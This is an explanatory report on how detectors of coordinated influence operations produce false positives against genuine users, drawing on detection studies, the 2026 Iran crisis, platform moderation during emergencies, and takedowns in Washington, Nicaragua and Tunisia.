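| Known campaigns | 5 : 15 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| Known campaigns | 2 : 18 | 0.980 | 0.971 |
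| Unseen campaigns and communities | 5 : 15 | 0.602 | 0.877 |
| Unseen campaigns and communities | 2 : 18 | 0.283 | 0.715 |

Detecting new operations matters most to a platform, since it has already removed the old ones. When tested on new operations, the classifier still found most of their activity, but many of its flags fell on genuine communities. Vargas and colleagues explain that the campaigns used different tactics, so patterns learned from one were of limited use for finding another.

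Precision fell from 0.602 to 0.283, which is about what the rarer operations alone would cause. The classifier faced an operation about one time in three at the first mixture and one time in nine at the other. If its recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, the formula above would predict a precision of 0.27. This calculation is rough, because the published figures are averages over many runs and the training data also changed. It implies that the classifier flagged between a fifth and a third of the genuine activity it had not seen before. On a real platform, genuine communities outnumber operations by far more than nine to one.

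Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook a genuine community for an operation. They could explain three of them. On one, Congress was reacting to the February 2019 State of the Union address, and on another, to the president's declaration of a national emergency that month. On the third, the UK Parliament was marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had little coordinated activity and no obvious trigger. Most errors in any one run came from days that the classifier did not regularly get wrong, so a platform could not fix the problem just by switching the classifier off during big political events.

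The test may understate the danger to protesters. Members of Congress are public figures with verified accounts, and no moderator would suspend them for tweeting about a presidential speech. An unknown activist who coordinated in the same way would be harder to clear. Vargas and colleagues expect political activists to resemble the two legislatures they studied, and they warn that forcing a yes-or-no answer could lead platforms to suspend legitimate users. But they had only four genuine communities and repeated them to fill the 15 or 18 places, so their error rates may not hold for other communities.

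### Results in 2026

More recent tests compare operations with control accounts. Silva and colleagues used the null model described earlier to rank accounts by suspicion, and measured the rankings by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen account from the operation ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, genuine accounts tend to rank as more suspicious than the operation's.

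The best of the eight variants that Silva and colleagues tried had an average AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations, but its results varied widely. It scored almost 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but 0.67 on a Chinese operation and 0.60 on an Iranian one. On another Iranian operation it scored 0.34, which means that a genuine account looked more suspicious than one from the operation in about two comparisons out of three. Six of the eight variants scored below 0.5 on that dataset, and the worst scored 0.22.

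Silva and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Their null model ignores shared interests, so the reversal may have occurred because the Iranian controls included people with an unusual cause in common. An investigator facing a new operation has no labels and so cannot tell in advance whether the method will work as it did for Venezuela or will put genuine users at the top of the list.

AUC also leaves out the base rate. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser made bots rarer in their data, Botometer's AUC stayed at 0.85 even though its precision fell. In Silva and colleagues' data from the United Arab Emirates, 2,822 of the 3,272 accounts left after filtering belonged to the operation, so a program that flagged every account would have a precision of 86 per cent. Data like these are reasonable for comparing ranking methods, but a platform can't use them to estimate how many genuine users it would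 wrongly flag.

Iannucci and colleagues tested a new method on 26 operations and reported F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Their best median F1 for a single type of action was 0.62, for reposting the same post. A detector with 62 per cent precision and 62 per cent recall would get that score. The best of 20 earlier methods had reached 0.39 on the same operations. Both tests gave the methods some help from the labels. The new method was given the number of the operation's accounts to look for, which a real investigator would not know. Across all operations and single types of action, its median F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the null model.

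Their work also shows how weak a dense cluster is as evidence. They built 199 networks, most of them covering one operation and one type of action. Under the null model that allows for viral items, an algorithm that did not know the operation's size found a significantly dense group in 184 of them. The group contained more of the operation's accounts than a random pick would plausibly have produced in only 84. An analyst who announced an operation every time the software found a significant cluster would often identify the wrong people.

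Combining evidence made this worse. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled all seven types of action, the groups they recovered had a median precision of between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the null model, so most accounts in a typical group were controls (ordinary users). These groups also had coordination scores between 1.5 and 3.8 times as high as those of the operations. By the software's own measure, some ordinary users were more coordinated than the operators, so its errors were not all misreadings of faint signals.

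### What changes when researchers add control accounts

Without genuine accounts for comparison, researchers cannot know whether a pattern is unusual. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, found that accounts Twitter had linked to different states retweeted, mentioned and replied to each other. They concluded that thirteen states had been cooperating intentionally. But they had assumed that any interaction between two state-linked accounts was part of a coordinated operation. Some states' accounts also rarely interacted with those of other states. The Russian accounts did so 356 times in almost 4.5 million tweets.

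Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the comparison with controls. For replies and retweets, they multiplied the share of an account's replies or retweets that went to the other state's accounts by the share of those accounts' posts that it replied to or retweeted. For example, an account that sent 10 of its 50 replies to a group with 200 posts would score 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. For other behaviour, such as sharing the same links or retweeting within ten seconds, they measured how similar the accounts were. They then tested whether scores were higher between two states' operations than between the corresponding control accounts.

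Pantè and colleagues ran 197 of these tests and found no significant result. The accounts from Egypt and the UAE had seemed connected to those from Qatar when the researchers looked only at the operations. When they compared the accounts with ordinary users, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so the accounts had no more contact than people discussing the same subjects would have.

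This removes the statistical support for the claim that the states cooperated in the cases that Pantè and colleagues could check, including the two partnerships that Wang and colleagues had presented as case studies, Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran. The states may still have cooperated, because Pantè and colleagues had controls for only some of the operations that Twitter had documented, and their data left out several of the thirteen states, including Serbia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. An analyst can easily make the same mistake with a protest movement. If she finds that its members shared the same links as a foreign operation, she still has to check how often other people interested in the subject shared them too.

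### Platforms supply the correct answers

To count errors, researchers need to know which accounts really belonged to an operation. Nearly all of these studies rely on a platform's own takedowns for this. The tests by Silva, Iannucci and Pantè and their colleagues all use a collection that Seckin, Pote and colleagues assembled from 26 removed campaigns (*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, 2024). Its controls are 303,000 accounts that had used the same hashtags as an operation on the same dates.

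If the platform removed genuine users by mistake, the test counts them as part of the operation. Suppose a takedown covered 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belonged to real dissidents. A detector that flagged all 1,000 would get a perfect score, although a tenth of its flags were wrong. A better detector that flagged only the other 900 would score lower, because it would appear to have missed 10 per cent of the operation. The three doubtful Reddit accounts that Schneider and colleagues examined may be examples of this.

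The labels also cover posts that weren't part of an operation, because Twitter released each account's full history. Seckin and colleagues point out that if an operator hijacked someone's account, the data includes the real owner's earlier posts. A classifier trained on such a history learns to treat an ordinary person's behaviour as a sign of manipulation.

Mislabeled control accounts can make a detector look worse than it is. Seckin and colleagues give the example of an operation that used the hashtag #crypto. The controls for that operation might include a spammer's network of fake accounts promoting a currency. If a detector flagged that network, the test would count false positives even though the detector had found real manipulation. Some of the control accounts in the dense groups that Iannucci and colleagues found could also be mislabeled, and nobody has checked them all by hand.

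The labels omit operations that no platform has caught, so the tests probably overstate how well detectors would find a more careful operator. Iannucci and colleagues got their best results from null models that control for little more than when an account or a type of action was active. They infer that the labelled operations did not try to imitate ordinary people's timing, and suggest this may be because Twitter had caught only the clumsy ones.

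They also suspect a problem with how Seckin and colleagues collected the controls. The data cover the full history of each operation account, sometimes many years, but include at most 100 posts from each control account, all from dates when it used one of the operation's hashtags. Two posts an hour apart look like a much more striking coincidence in a five-year record than in a one-day record. A method can therefore separate the two groups partly by how much of their history the researchers collected. That advantage would disappear on a live platform, where the operator and the activist both have complete histories.

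Researchers have a few ways to reduce their dependence on takedowns. *Attentional DoS* (2026) cites work by Gopalakrishnan and others that identifies campaigns by looking for accounts that post in unison and delete the posts immediately afterwards. This method does not require a platform's decision, but it covers only operators who delete their posts. For bot detection, *Social Bots* (2023) recommends labelling a batch of accounts from the setting where the program will be used. For a protest, researchers would have to confirm that a sample of the protesters are real, which is difficult when some of them are hiding from their government.

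None of the tests above includes a group of confirmed protesters, so they don't show how often a detector would flag dissidents. Researchers have measured false positives among legislators, academics, journalists and people who happened to use the same hashtag as an operation.

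## Why do emergencies make wrong flags more likely?

A war, a crackdown or an epidemic changes how real people behave online and makes companies and officials want faster answers. Error rates measured in quiet months are therefore a poor guide to the weeks when a wrong flag can do the most damage. Much of the recent evidence comes from Iran, where large protests began in late December 2025. By most reports, security forces killed thousands of people. The government shut down the internet on 8 January 2026, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February.

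### Everybody reacts to the same event

A classifier learns what genuine behaviour looks like from past examples. After a massacre or a missile strike, thousands of people who seldom post about politics may share the same video and hashtag within an hour. Compared with those examples, they look coordinated, as members of Congress did when the president declared a national emergency in February 2019. Newer examples would help, but someone must first establish which of the new accounts are genuine, and in the first days nobody has. Operators also change their behaviour, and Vargas and colleagues found that a single campaign's coordination tactics could vary over time.

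Emergencies also bring in new accounts, which investigators commonly treat as suspicious. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, took up two Instagram posts supporting Iran's security forces. Its *Potential State-Backed Influence Campaigns Under Scrutiny in Iran Case* (2026) gives two signs, besides the content, that the posts might belong to an influence operation. The usernames contained a code associated with a pro-Iranian hacking group, and both accounts were less than two months old. The code is fairly specific evidence, but the accounts' age is much weaker evidence.

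IIBSA, a German institute that studies antisemitism, used a longer list of signs when it helped to analyse comments about Iran. Its *Influence Campaign and Bot Networks in Support of the Iranian Regime* mentions new accounts, usernames with long strings of digits, few followers and hardly any original posts. Somebody who joined Instagram in the second week of the protests, used a string of digits to hide her name and only commented on the news would match all four.

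Frequent username changes are just as ambiguous. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, found two networks of pro-Iranian accounts on X during the first month of the war. According to its report *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), 80 per cent of the accounts in one network had changed their usernames since the war began. Swiss journalists saw accounts that supported the Iranian opposition change theirs within two weeks, and some of the owners later deleted posts. An operator might change a username to escape a ban, and an Iranian with family in Tehran might do so to avoid being recognised. ISD had better evidence than the changes themselves, since many of the new names imitated news outlets and the accounts mostly reposted each other.

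### Shutdowns make a domestic movement look foreign

When a government cuts or filters the internet, people who still get through often use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another computer. The platform then receives that computer's address, which may be in another country. X shows users where an account is based. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *New X feature exposes foreign run Gaza accounts* describes anti-government activists who appeared to be posting from inside Iran but whose accounts displayed foreign locations with warning markers. The group campaigns against foreign-run accounts, so it had no obvious reason to make excuses for the activists' foreign locations.

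Such a label can quickly become an accusation. In November 2025, Israel's foreign ministry called Motasem Dalloul, who reports from Gaza, a fake journalist because X's new feature placed his account in Poland. Soch Fact Check found that he was not in Poland and that the feature did not reliably show a user's current location.

Emigrants also make wrong flags more likely because they post from abroad. During an internet shutdown, they may be almost the only people able to speak publicly for relatives at home. An analyst who mapped the accounts calling for change in Iran in mid-January would have found most of them in other countries, even if every account belonged to an Iranian who sincerely cared about the outcome.

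Shutdowns can also expose operations, when accounts that claim to be based elsewhere go silent. Cyabra, an Israeli disinformation-detection company, had been following 1,300 fake profiles that posted about British politics. They disappeared for 16 days after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, according to JTA's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel*. This is good evidence that someone ran them from Iran, since an Iranian shutdown would not disconnect real British voters. It is less direct evidence that the Iranian state was in charge, although Cyabra presented it that way.

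The same test proves less about people who present themselves as Iranians. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, described a network that attacked Donald Trump and the exiled opposition figure Reza Pahlavi, and placed it in Iran partly because its activity fell sharply after the shutdown of 8 January (FDD, 2026). The drop is evidence that the accounts were in Iran, but sincere government supporters there would have gone quiet too. The test would be even less reliable for opposition accounts, because those that kept posting would look foreign just for having a connection.

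### How broadcasters separated bots from emigrants

Several European public broadcasters faced this problem when they examined at least 17.5 million comments posted on their Instagram and Facebook pages between April 2025 and March 2026. In July 2026 they published Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, which reports more suspected coordination about Iran than about any other subject.

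The largest coordinated community in the data supported Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, and produced tens of thousands of comments. One near-identical paragraph about the internet shutdown appeared hundreds of times on the pages of six broadcasters. Commenters on several broadcasters' pages also used the hashtag #DigitalBlackoutlran, with a lowercase "l" in place of the capital "I" in "Iran". The two letters look alike in many typefaces, so the error implies that people were copying from a common source. The Austrian broadcaster ORF found traces of the hashtag on the messaging app Telegram but could not establish where it began.

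Most of the broadcasters that found this community nevertheless judged that the majority of its accounts probably belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora. Alberto Fittarelli, a disinformation expert at the University of Toronto, told ORF that real people largely led the movement. He also saw automated accounts supporting it, and others that were probably real but highly coordinated across platforms.

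The broadcasters were more confident that a group on the other side was fake. On 24 January more than 200 accounts posted the same sentence on the page of the German news programme Tagesschau, hoping that every demonstrator in Iran would be harshly punished. Over 190 of them did so within one minute. The accounts were new and had hardly posted before, and there were some signs that they were based in India. In a separate case, another German broadcaster had found similar accounts belonging to companies that sell likes and comments.

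Both groups used copied text, so it could not distinguish them. The broadcasters seem to have relied on how quickly the comments arrived and what the profiles looked like. Kim Robin Stoller of IIBSA said of the bursts of identical comments on Tagesschau's page that "no human types like that". That is true, but supporters who receive a text on Telegram paste it, and a large channel could also produce a burst. The one-minute burst is convincing mainly when combined with the empty profiles and the resemblance to a known commercial service.

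The evidence is weaker for one part of the opposition activity, a set of comments that looked automated to Tagesschau. They were posted minutes apart, and nearly all contained the words "King Reza Pahlavi". Fittarelli's opinion supports the view that such bots exist. But the phrase is a slogan, and people at a rally would also repeat it minutes apart. The broadcasters published no cutoff, error rate or check of commenters' identities, so how they separated real accounts from automated ones remains an informed judgement.

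ORF obtained firmer evidence about a different network, which had posted antisemitic comments. Its reporters followed the accounts to other Instagram pages and reached an influencer who had bought comments from a Turkish agency. This showed that the network was commercial, although ORF could not discover who had paid for the antisemitic comments. The investigation did not determine who was behind any of the messages about Iran. Its opening nevertheless describes Iran as the subject with the most "coordinated inauthentic activity", so a reader who stopped there could easily mistake the diaspora's campaign for a fake one.

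### Lower cutoffs and fewer reviewers

Companies can also knowingly accept more wrong removals. When violent posts surged on Meta's platforms after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the company lowered the scores at which its classifiers automatically removed graphic, hateful or threatening material from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board explains that this made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts but more likely to remove acceptable ones. According to The Times of Israel's *Oversight Board rules Facebook wrongfully removed 2 Israel-Hamas war posts*, Meta had not restored the old cutoffs as of 11 December.

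One of the posts that Meta wrongly removed showed dead and injured Palestinians, including children, after an apparent strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier's score and without human review. These classifiers judge a post's content and do not look for fake accounts, so this was not a false influence-operation flag. But any detector that uses a score and a cutoff has the same tradeoff, because a lower cutoff catches more of what the detector targets but also flags more legitimate posts.

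YouTube's figures from early in the pandemic give some idea of what happens when fewer people review content. Early in 2020 the company sent many of its reviewers home and had to choose between removing less and relying more on its software. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says it chose to rely on the software, knowing that this would remove some videos that broke no rule. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled in the second quarter, the first full quarter under this policy.

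YouTube removed about 11 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 in the first quarter to 325,000 in the second. YouTube reinstated 25 per cent of the appealed videos in the first quarter and 50 per cent, or 161,000 videos, in the second.

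Those reinstatements equal about 1.5 per cent of all removals. The true share of mistakes was probably higher, since users appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals and some with a good case will not have bothered. But the 50 per cent should not be applied to all 11 million videos, because some 3.2 million were spam and spammers have little reason to appeal. The pandemic also changed what people uploaded, so the quarter was not a controlled experiment.

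Appeals on Instagram fell to zero in the same quarter, and Facebook had very few, according to EFF. Meta, then called Facebook, had warned users that it might not consider their appeals. Counting successful appeals would therefore have missed any mistakes Instagram made that quarter.

YouTube's figures are good evidence that less review can mean more mistakes, but they don't give an error rate for influence-operation takedowns. A reviewer can often judge a video by watching it, but an investigator judging a suspected operation has to find out who runs the accounts, which takes longer and needs evidence from outside the posts. A staff shortage could therefore do more harm to these investigations. Mistakes also have different consequences, since YouTube mostly withheld penalties from users whose videos it removed without human review, whereas a network takedown removes whole accounts. However,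 platforms usually have investigators confirm an operation before removing it, and YouTube's figures don't show whether emergencies weaken that step.

### Would more operators offset more errors?

If an emergency raises the false positive rate in the earlier example from 1 to 5 per cent, precision falls from about 8 per cent to under 2 per cent.

Operators also concentrate on emergencies, however, and a higher base rate would raise precision again. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

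$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{r}{f}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

If $f$ grows fivefold and recall stays the same, the ratio of operated to genuine accounts must also grow fivefold to bring precision back to 8 per cent. With 999,000 genuine accounts, the number of operated accounts would have to rise from 1,000 to 5,000, and the base rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If the event also doubled the number of genuine accounts in the discussion, there would have to be 10,000 operated accounts.

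Even if precision fully recovered, the detector would still wrongly flag 49,950 people, five times as many as before the emergency.

The available evidence shows that operators move quickly, but not that their numbers grow fivefold. Researchers at Clemson University studied fake British and Irish accounts that had promoted Scottish independence and Irish reunification. The Jerusalem Post reports that the accounts switched to Iranian propaganda within 24 hours of the start of the war. Such a switch raises the operation's share of the conversation about the war without adding accounts to the platform. The two networks that ISD studied had only about 20 accounts each, yet their posts drew more than a billion views in a month. A platform may have good reason to act quickly against accounts with that much reach, even though they barely change the base rate.

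The base rate can be far higher in one place than across a platform. On 2 March, 153 of the 414 comments under a post by the German broadcaster ZDFheute contained an identical call for Muslims to take violent revenge on the West. If each comment came from a different account and all 153 belonged to an operation, a detector with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate would have a precision of about 91 per cent there. The same detector would be useless in a search of the whole platform, where the base rate is much lower. An investigator who starts from a suspicious burst of comments can therefore tolerate a higher error rate than one who searches everyone discussing the war.

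### Governments want answers quickly

Officials sometimes announce an operation before anyone has checked the accounts. In May 2020 Lea Gabrielle, who led a US government office that exposed foreign propaganda, presented a network of thousands of Twitter accounts that praised China's response to Covid-19. The US State Department (2020) called the accounts inauthentic, and Gabrielle thought it "highly probable" that the Chinese government had coordinated them. CNN's *Twitter disputes State Department claims China coordinated coronavirus disinformation accounts* reported the same day that Twitter's initial review did not support the claim. Eastern Mirror reported that several of the accounts belonged to government bodies, charities and journalists.

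China was running covert accounts on Twitter at the time. ProPublica's *How China built a Twitter propaganda machine* linked a group of them to a Beijing marketing company that had a contract with a state news agency. So the State Department could be right that there was a Chinese operation and still be wrong about many of the accounts on its list. Companies also make mistakes when they act quickly. In February 2022, Twitter wrongly suspended people who were documenting Russian troop movements.

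During the 2026 war Israel pressed Meta to remove posts, according to The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026). The posts included mourning for Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, support for Iran's retaliation, and pictures of missile damage. Israel also objected to posts expressing outrage at an Israeli minister's visit to the Al-Aqsa Mosque. In some cases the state attorney's office alleged only that a post broke Meta's rules, not that it was illegal. Those rules forbid many kinds of praise for Iran's Revolutionary Guard but do not similarly restrict praise for the American or Israeli armed forces.

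Meta complied with some of the requests but would not tell The Intercept how many. It said it judges every report by its own policies, regardless of who sends it. The requests reused wording about the 7 October 2023 attack from Israel's earlier requests during the war in Gaza. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, inferred that the Israeli officials did not expect a careful review. A source told The Intercept that Meta had so far declined to impose a blanket ban on images of war damage in Israel.

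### Mistakes in both directions during the Iran crisis

Iranians who opposed their government also lost posts. In February 2026, two Instagram users posted videos of bodies. The captions said the bodies were in a Tehran hospital and in the morgues of Mashhad after the crackdown. One user said they were a journalist, and the other wanted to help families find their dead. Meta removed both videos for graphic content and restored them only after the Oversight Board raised the cases. The Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) notes that such footage has much of its value in the first hours and days, so restoring it later does not undo the harm. It adds that such mistakes can erase evidence of abuses when a government has already cut off the internet.

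Meanwhile Meta left up the two posts that supported the security forces and that the Board suspected of belonging to an influence operation. Several users had reported them, and one complained to the Board that they were propaganda meant to frighten dissidents. Meta may therefore leave up an operation's posts of a motorcycle convoy while removing a witness's evidence of the crackdown because it shows a corpse.

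The Board criticised Meta for both kinds of mistake again in October 2026. Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections. The Oversight Board (2026) called this an enforcement error that Meta's own safeguards should have caught. It could not see why the account was missing from a programme that gives important civic groups a human review before Meta acts against them.

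These 2026 removals show that Meta's ordinary checks failed to protect political speech during a crisis, and Meta would need some of the same checks to catch a false influence-operation flag. None of the removals is a confirmed case of Meta mistaking dissidents for a foreign operation. The No Kings removal was an error whose cause the Board did not specify, and the others involved content rules.

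American opponents of the war face a more direct risk if governments and platforms automate the search for propaganda. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found 19 core accounts spreading Iranian narratives on the social network Bluesky, deeply embedded in 15 communities. It recommends using AI agents to detect and dismantle propaganda networks. Iran's messages work by appealing to Americans who already dislike foreign wars, so many people around those 19 accounts will have reached the same opinion on their own. An agent that judged accounts by their arguments or connections would have trouble avoiding flagging these people too.

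## What do platform takedown records show about genuine dissenters?

The best-documented case of a platform removing a real protest along with a covert operation is still the July 2018 case in Washington. Facebook published its evidence on the day of the takedown, and the organisers gave their side to reporters that week. Later cases usually left far fewer records, often a short apology from the company and a list of names compiled by local activists.

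### The Washington protest

The takedown covered eight Facebook pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts. More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages, and almost all of them followed one of the four largest. One of those four was "Resisters", a page of feminist memes and event notices with about 20,000 followers. It had created the event page for "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", and about 2,600 people had marked themselves as interested in the event.

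According to Gleicher, investigators reached the Resisters page through an account of Russia's Internet Research Agency that Facebook had disabled in 2017. The account had once shared a Resisters event, and Facebook then discovered that an agency account had also been one of the page's administrators for seven minutes. The people running the network hid themselves more carefully than the agency had. They used VPNs and internet phone services and paid third parties to place their advertisements, and Facebook found no Russian IP addresses. In Facebook's (2018) press call transcript, Stamos called the seven-minute link "interesting but not determinative".

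HuffPost thought the evidence for deleting the event was thin, and seven minutes is very little evidence of who ran a page for sixteen months. But Facebook used those minutes as a lead and a hint of a Russian connection. It removed the page because it had concluded that the people who set it up were using false identities. Facebook published little evidence for that conclusion. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), with whom it had shared the pages, noticed mistakes in English that are typical of Russian speakers, and some of the best evidence comes from one of the protesters.

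Brendan Orsinger, a Washington activist, had worked with Resisters on a protest in January 2018. An administrator called Mary then invited him to help run the page. When he suggested meeting in person, she put him off, and he accepted this because many activists have good reasons to stay in the background. He later told Vice that he believed Mary had been part of the operation. He also said that many of the people behind Resisters were legitimate activists, and Gleicher confirmed on the press call that the pages had both real and fake administrators.

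The organisers did not dispute that Resisters had created the event page, but said the protest did not depend on it. Mark Lance of Shut It Down DC, the coalition behind the protest, told WGBH that planning began offline in June, when white supremacists announced their rally, among activists who already knew each other. A local organiser, Dylan Petrohilos, took over the event page, and the coalition filled it with its own messages, graphics and videos. This is the organisers' own account, but Facebook also accepted that the co-hosts were genuine, saying they had "unwittingly" helped to build interest. EFF objected to the word "unwittingly" because the co-hosts knew which protest they were promoting.

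Facebook said it had to act quickly because the event was less than two weeks away. Gleicher added on the press call that leaving the event up could bring unwelcome attention to everyone who had signed up. That was a reasonable worry, since they were about to confront neo-Nazis. But Facebook could have hidden the guest list, or removed Resisters as a host and left the event to Petrohilos. It had done something similar in Egypt in 2010. EFF recalls that Facebook took down "We Are All Khaled Said", the page that later called the protests of 25 January 2011, because its administrator used a false name. After NGOs intervened, the company let the page stay up on condition that someone else became its administrator.

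Facebook had identified the first of the pages about two weeks before the takedown, but the organisers had almost no warning. At 9.26 the evening before, one of its outreach staff emailed Orsinger to arrange a time to discuss "an event you are listed as a host of". The email did not mention a fake page or a deletion, and several activists took it for spam or phishing. An earlier and franker message might have alerted the operators, who shared pages with some of the people Facebook would have written to. That risk justifies silence before the takedown, but it does not explain why Facebook had to delete the event once it had removed the fake accounts.

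Afterwards the same employee assured Orsinger that the removal had "nothing to do with you or your Page" and offered to publicise a new event. The organisers created one, and its numbers eventually came close to those of the original. Thousands of counter-protesters still turned out against about two dozen white supremacists, though nobody knows how many people the removal put off.

Facebook deliberately did not name a country, but others did the same day, and the protesters acquired a foreign label as a result. *Facebook Removes Bad Actors From Attempting to Meddle With Midterm Elections* (Vanian, 2018) quotes Senator Mark Warner blaming the Kremlin. NPR (2018) quotes Richard Burr, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, saying much the same. Even EFF, while defending the protesters, overstated what Facebook had found and had to publish a correction a week later. Petrohilos told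 HuffPost that reporters were calling to ask, "So, are you Russia?"

### When real accounts fall with fake ones

In October 2019 Facebook set out when it would remove real people's accounts together with the fake ones around them. Gleicher announced that, in domestic campaigns with no government behind them, Facebook would remove "all inauthentic and authentic accounts, Pages and groups directly involved" if fake accounts were central to the campaign. If a government or a foreign actor was responsible, the company would remove everything on the platform connected to the operation or to the people and organisations behind it.

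Suppose five neighbours run a page against a new mine, and one of them secretly writes most of its posts through a dozen fake profiles. Under the domestic rule, Facebook may remove all five neighbours' own accounts if it considers them directly involved. If it decides that a rival mining company abroad is running the campaign through them, it may also remove the football club page that one of them manages. If Facebook is wrong about the foreign direction, real users can therefore lose pages that had nothing to do with the campaign.

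There is a good argument for removing authentic accounts, since the person directing fake accounts could use a real one to rebuild. But the announcement did not define "directly involved". Orsinger helped to run Resisters for months because somebody had deceived him, and that is direct involvement in any ordinary sense. Facebook let him keep his account in 2018, but nothing in the 2019 wording exempts a person in his position.

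Under the rule, a platform can remove a real person's account without breaking its own policy, so showing that a removed user is real no longer proves that the removal was a mistake.

### Nicaragua's real people

Much of the argument over Nicaragua depends on that distinction. On 1 November 2021, days before a presidential election, Meta announced that it had removed a troll farm run by the government and the ruling Sandinista party. The users it removed supported a government that had jailed its main challengers, so they were hardly dissenters. The case is still relevant because some of them came forward under their own names to say they were not fake.

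The operation was real. Meta's investigators traced most of it to the headquarters of the postal service, with smaller groups of fake accounts in the Supreme Court and the social security institute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook cancels 937 accounts linked to Nicaraguan government* (2021). Some of the accounts posed as students from a university at the centre of the 2018 protests. DFRLab's *Multi-platform troll farm linked to Nicaraguan government* (2021) reports that posting dropped at lunchtime and outside office hours. DFRLab is Facebook's research partner, so it is not a fully independent source, but Nicaraguan journalists had earlier described about 100 people running the operation from the postal headquarters.

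Norton, a journalist at The Grayzone who sides with the Sandinistas, interviewed more than two dozen of the people who had lost accounts. One of them, Ligia Sevilla, had posted a video saying she was neither a bot nor a troll. Norton reports that Twitter then suspended her and several others who had posted similar videos. He calls Meta's finding "demonstrably false" because these people exist, but their existence does not disprove it. A civil servant can run ten fake accounts from her desk and still have a genuine one, which Meta also removes under its rule.

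Meta's *October 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) also leaves a gap. It repeats the rule that Meta removes authentic accounts along with fake ones, but gives only a combined total. That total doesn't show whether Sevilla worked for the operation or was an enthusiast who shared its posts. In *Facebook dismantles Nicaraguan government "troll farm", deletes hundreds of fake FSLN accounts*, Largaespada uses the rule to explain why some accounts with no direct link to the network also disappeared. But the rule covers only accounts that were directly involved, so if Largaespada is right about those accounts, Meta went further than its own policy allowed.

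Meta admitted no error. Confidencial, a Nicaraguan outlet critical of the government, later searched for 240 of the removed accounts, pages and groups for its investigation *"Lazaro" accounts*. It found 84 of them posting again, usually under the same name or a close variant. These returns are evidence of weak enforcement, not that Meta had reconsidered.

### Tunisia's "technical error"

On 29 and 30 May 2020, dozens of Tunisians found that Facebook had disabled their accounts. Local organisations compiled a list of more than 60, according to Access Now's *Transparency required* (2020). The list included the radio host Haythem El Mekki, the blogger Sarah Ben Hamadi and the musician Bendir Man, along with many people who had no public following. Facebook told them they were ineligible to use the service and that the decision was final.

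Less than a week later the company told journalists that it had restored a small number of profiles removed by a "technical error". On 5 June, Facebook's *May 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) announced the removal of 182 accounts, 446 pages and 96 groups from Tunisia for foreign interference. It traced them to UReputation, a public relations firm whose fake accounts had posed as locals in other African countries. The network had spent about $331,000 on advertising. DFRLab (2020) had been investigating the firm since September 2019 and published its findings the same day.

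Facebook never publicly explained whether the journalists and musicians had lost their accounts because of this operation. Andy Carvin, the lead author of DFRLab's report, thought so. He told Meshkal (*Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists*, 2020) that the innocent accounts "came down at the exact moment" that the operation's did, but were not on the list of accounts Facebook had shared with DFRLab. He was "almost certain it was an accident". El Mekki, relying partly on a source he would not name, believed that Facebook had treated as part of the firm anyone who was friends with a UReputation employee, shared a group with one or helped one run a page.

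The timing makes a connection likely. El Mekki's mechanism is also plausible, though it is only his own reconstruction. In a small professional world where DJs, bloggers and publicists know each other, it would catch the kind of people who lost their accounts.

Whether users got their accounts back depended heavily on whom they knew. Benoit Delmas, a French journalist based in Tunisia, recovered his account within minutes after his newspaper contacted Facebook's Paris office. A restaurant owner got his back half an hour after speaking to IWatch, a Tunisian transparency group with a special reporting channel to the company. Other users sent in their identity papers through the ordinary complaints page, and Facebook refused their appeals. ARTICLE 19's *Tunisia* (2020) collects statements from artists who were still locked out after the announcement, including Deena Abdelwahed, a performer whose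 record contract required her to keep up a social media presence.

IWatch asked Facebook to review 56 accounts, and Facebook restored 22 of them, plus six that others had raised. After the June announcement, IWatch reviewed its requests and found that 13 of the 56 people, nearly a quarter, had worked for UReputation, the firm behind the operation. IWatch, a careful local group, had taken them for innocent bystanders. Facebook had restored none of those 13 accounts, according to IWatch's president, although another activist told Meshkal that some accounts linked to the firm did return. Another 21 people with no known connection to the firm were still without their accounts.

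Facebook did not call these 21 people, who were Tunisian, foreign agents. The foreign interference was a Tunisian firm pretending to be local in countries such as Togo. But the announcement gave no names or criteria, so it cast suspicion on everyone who had lost an account that week. Hamdi Toukebri, a DJ with no admitted link to UReputation, said IWatch stopped answering him once the announcement appeared.

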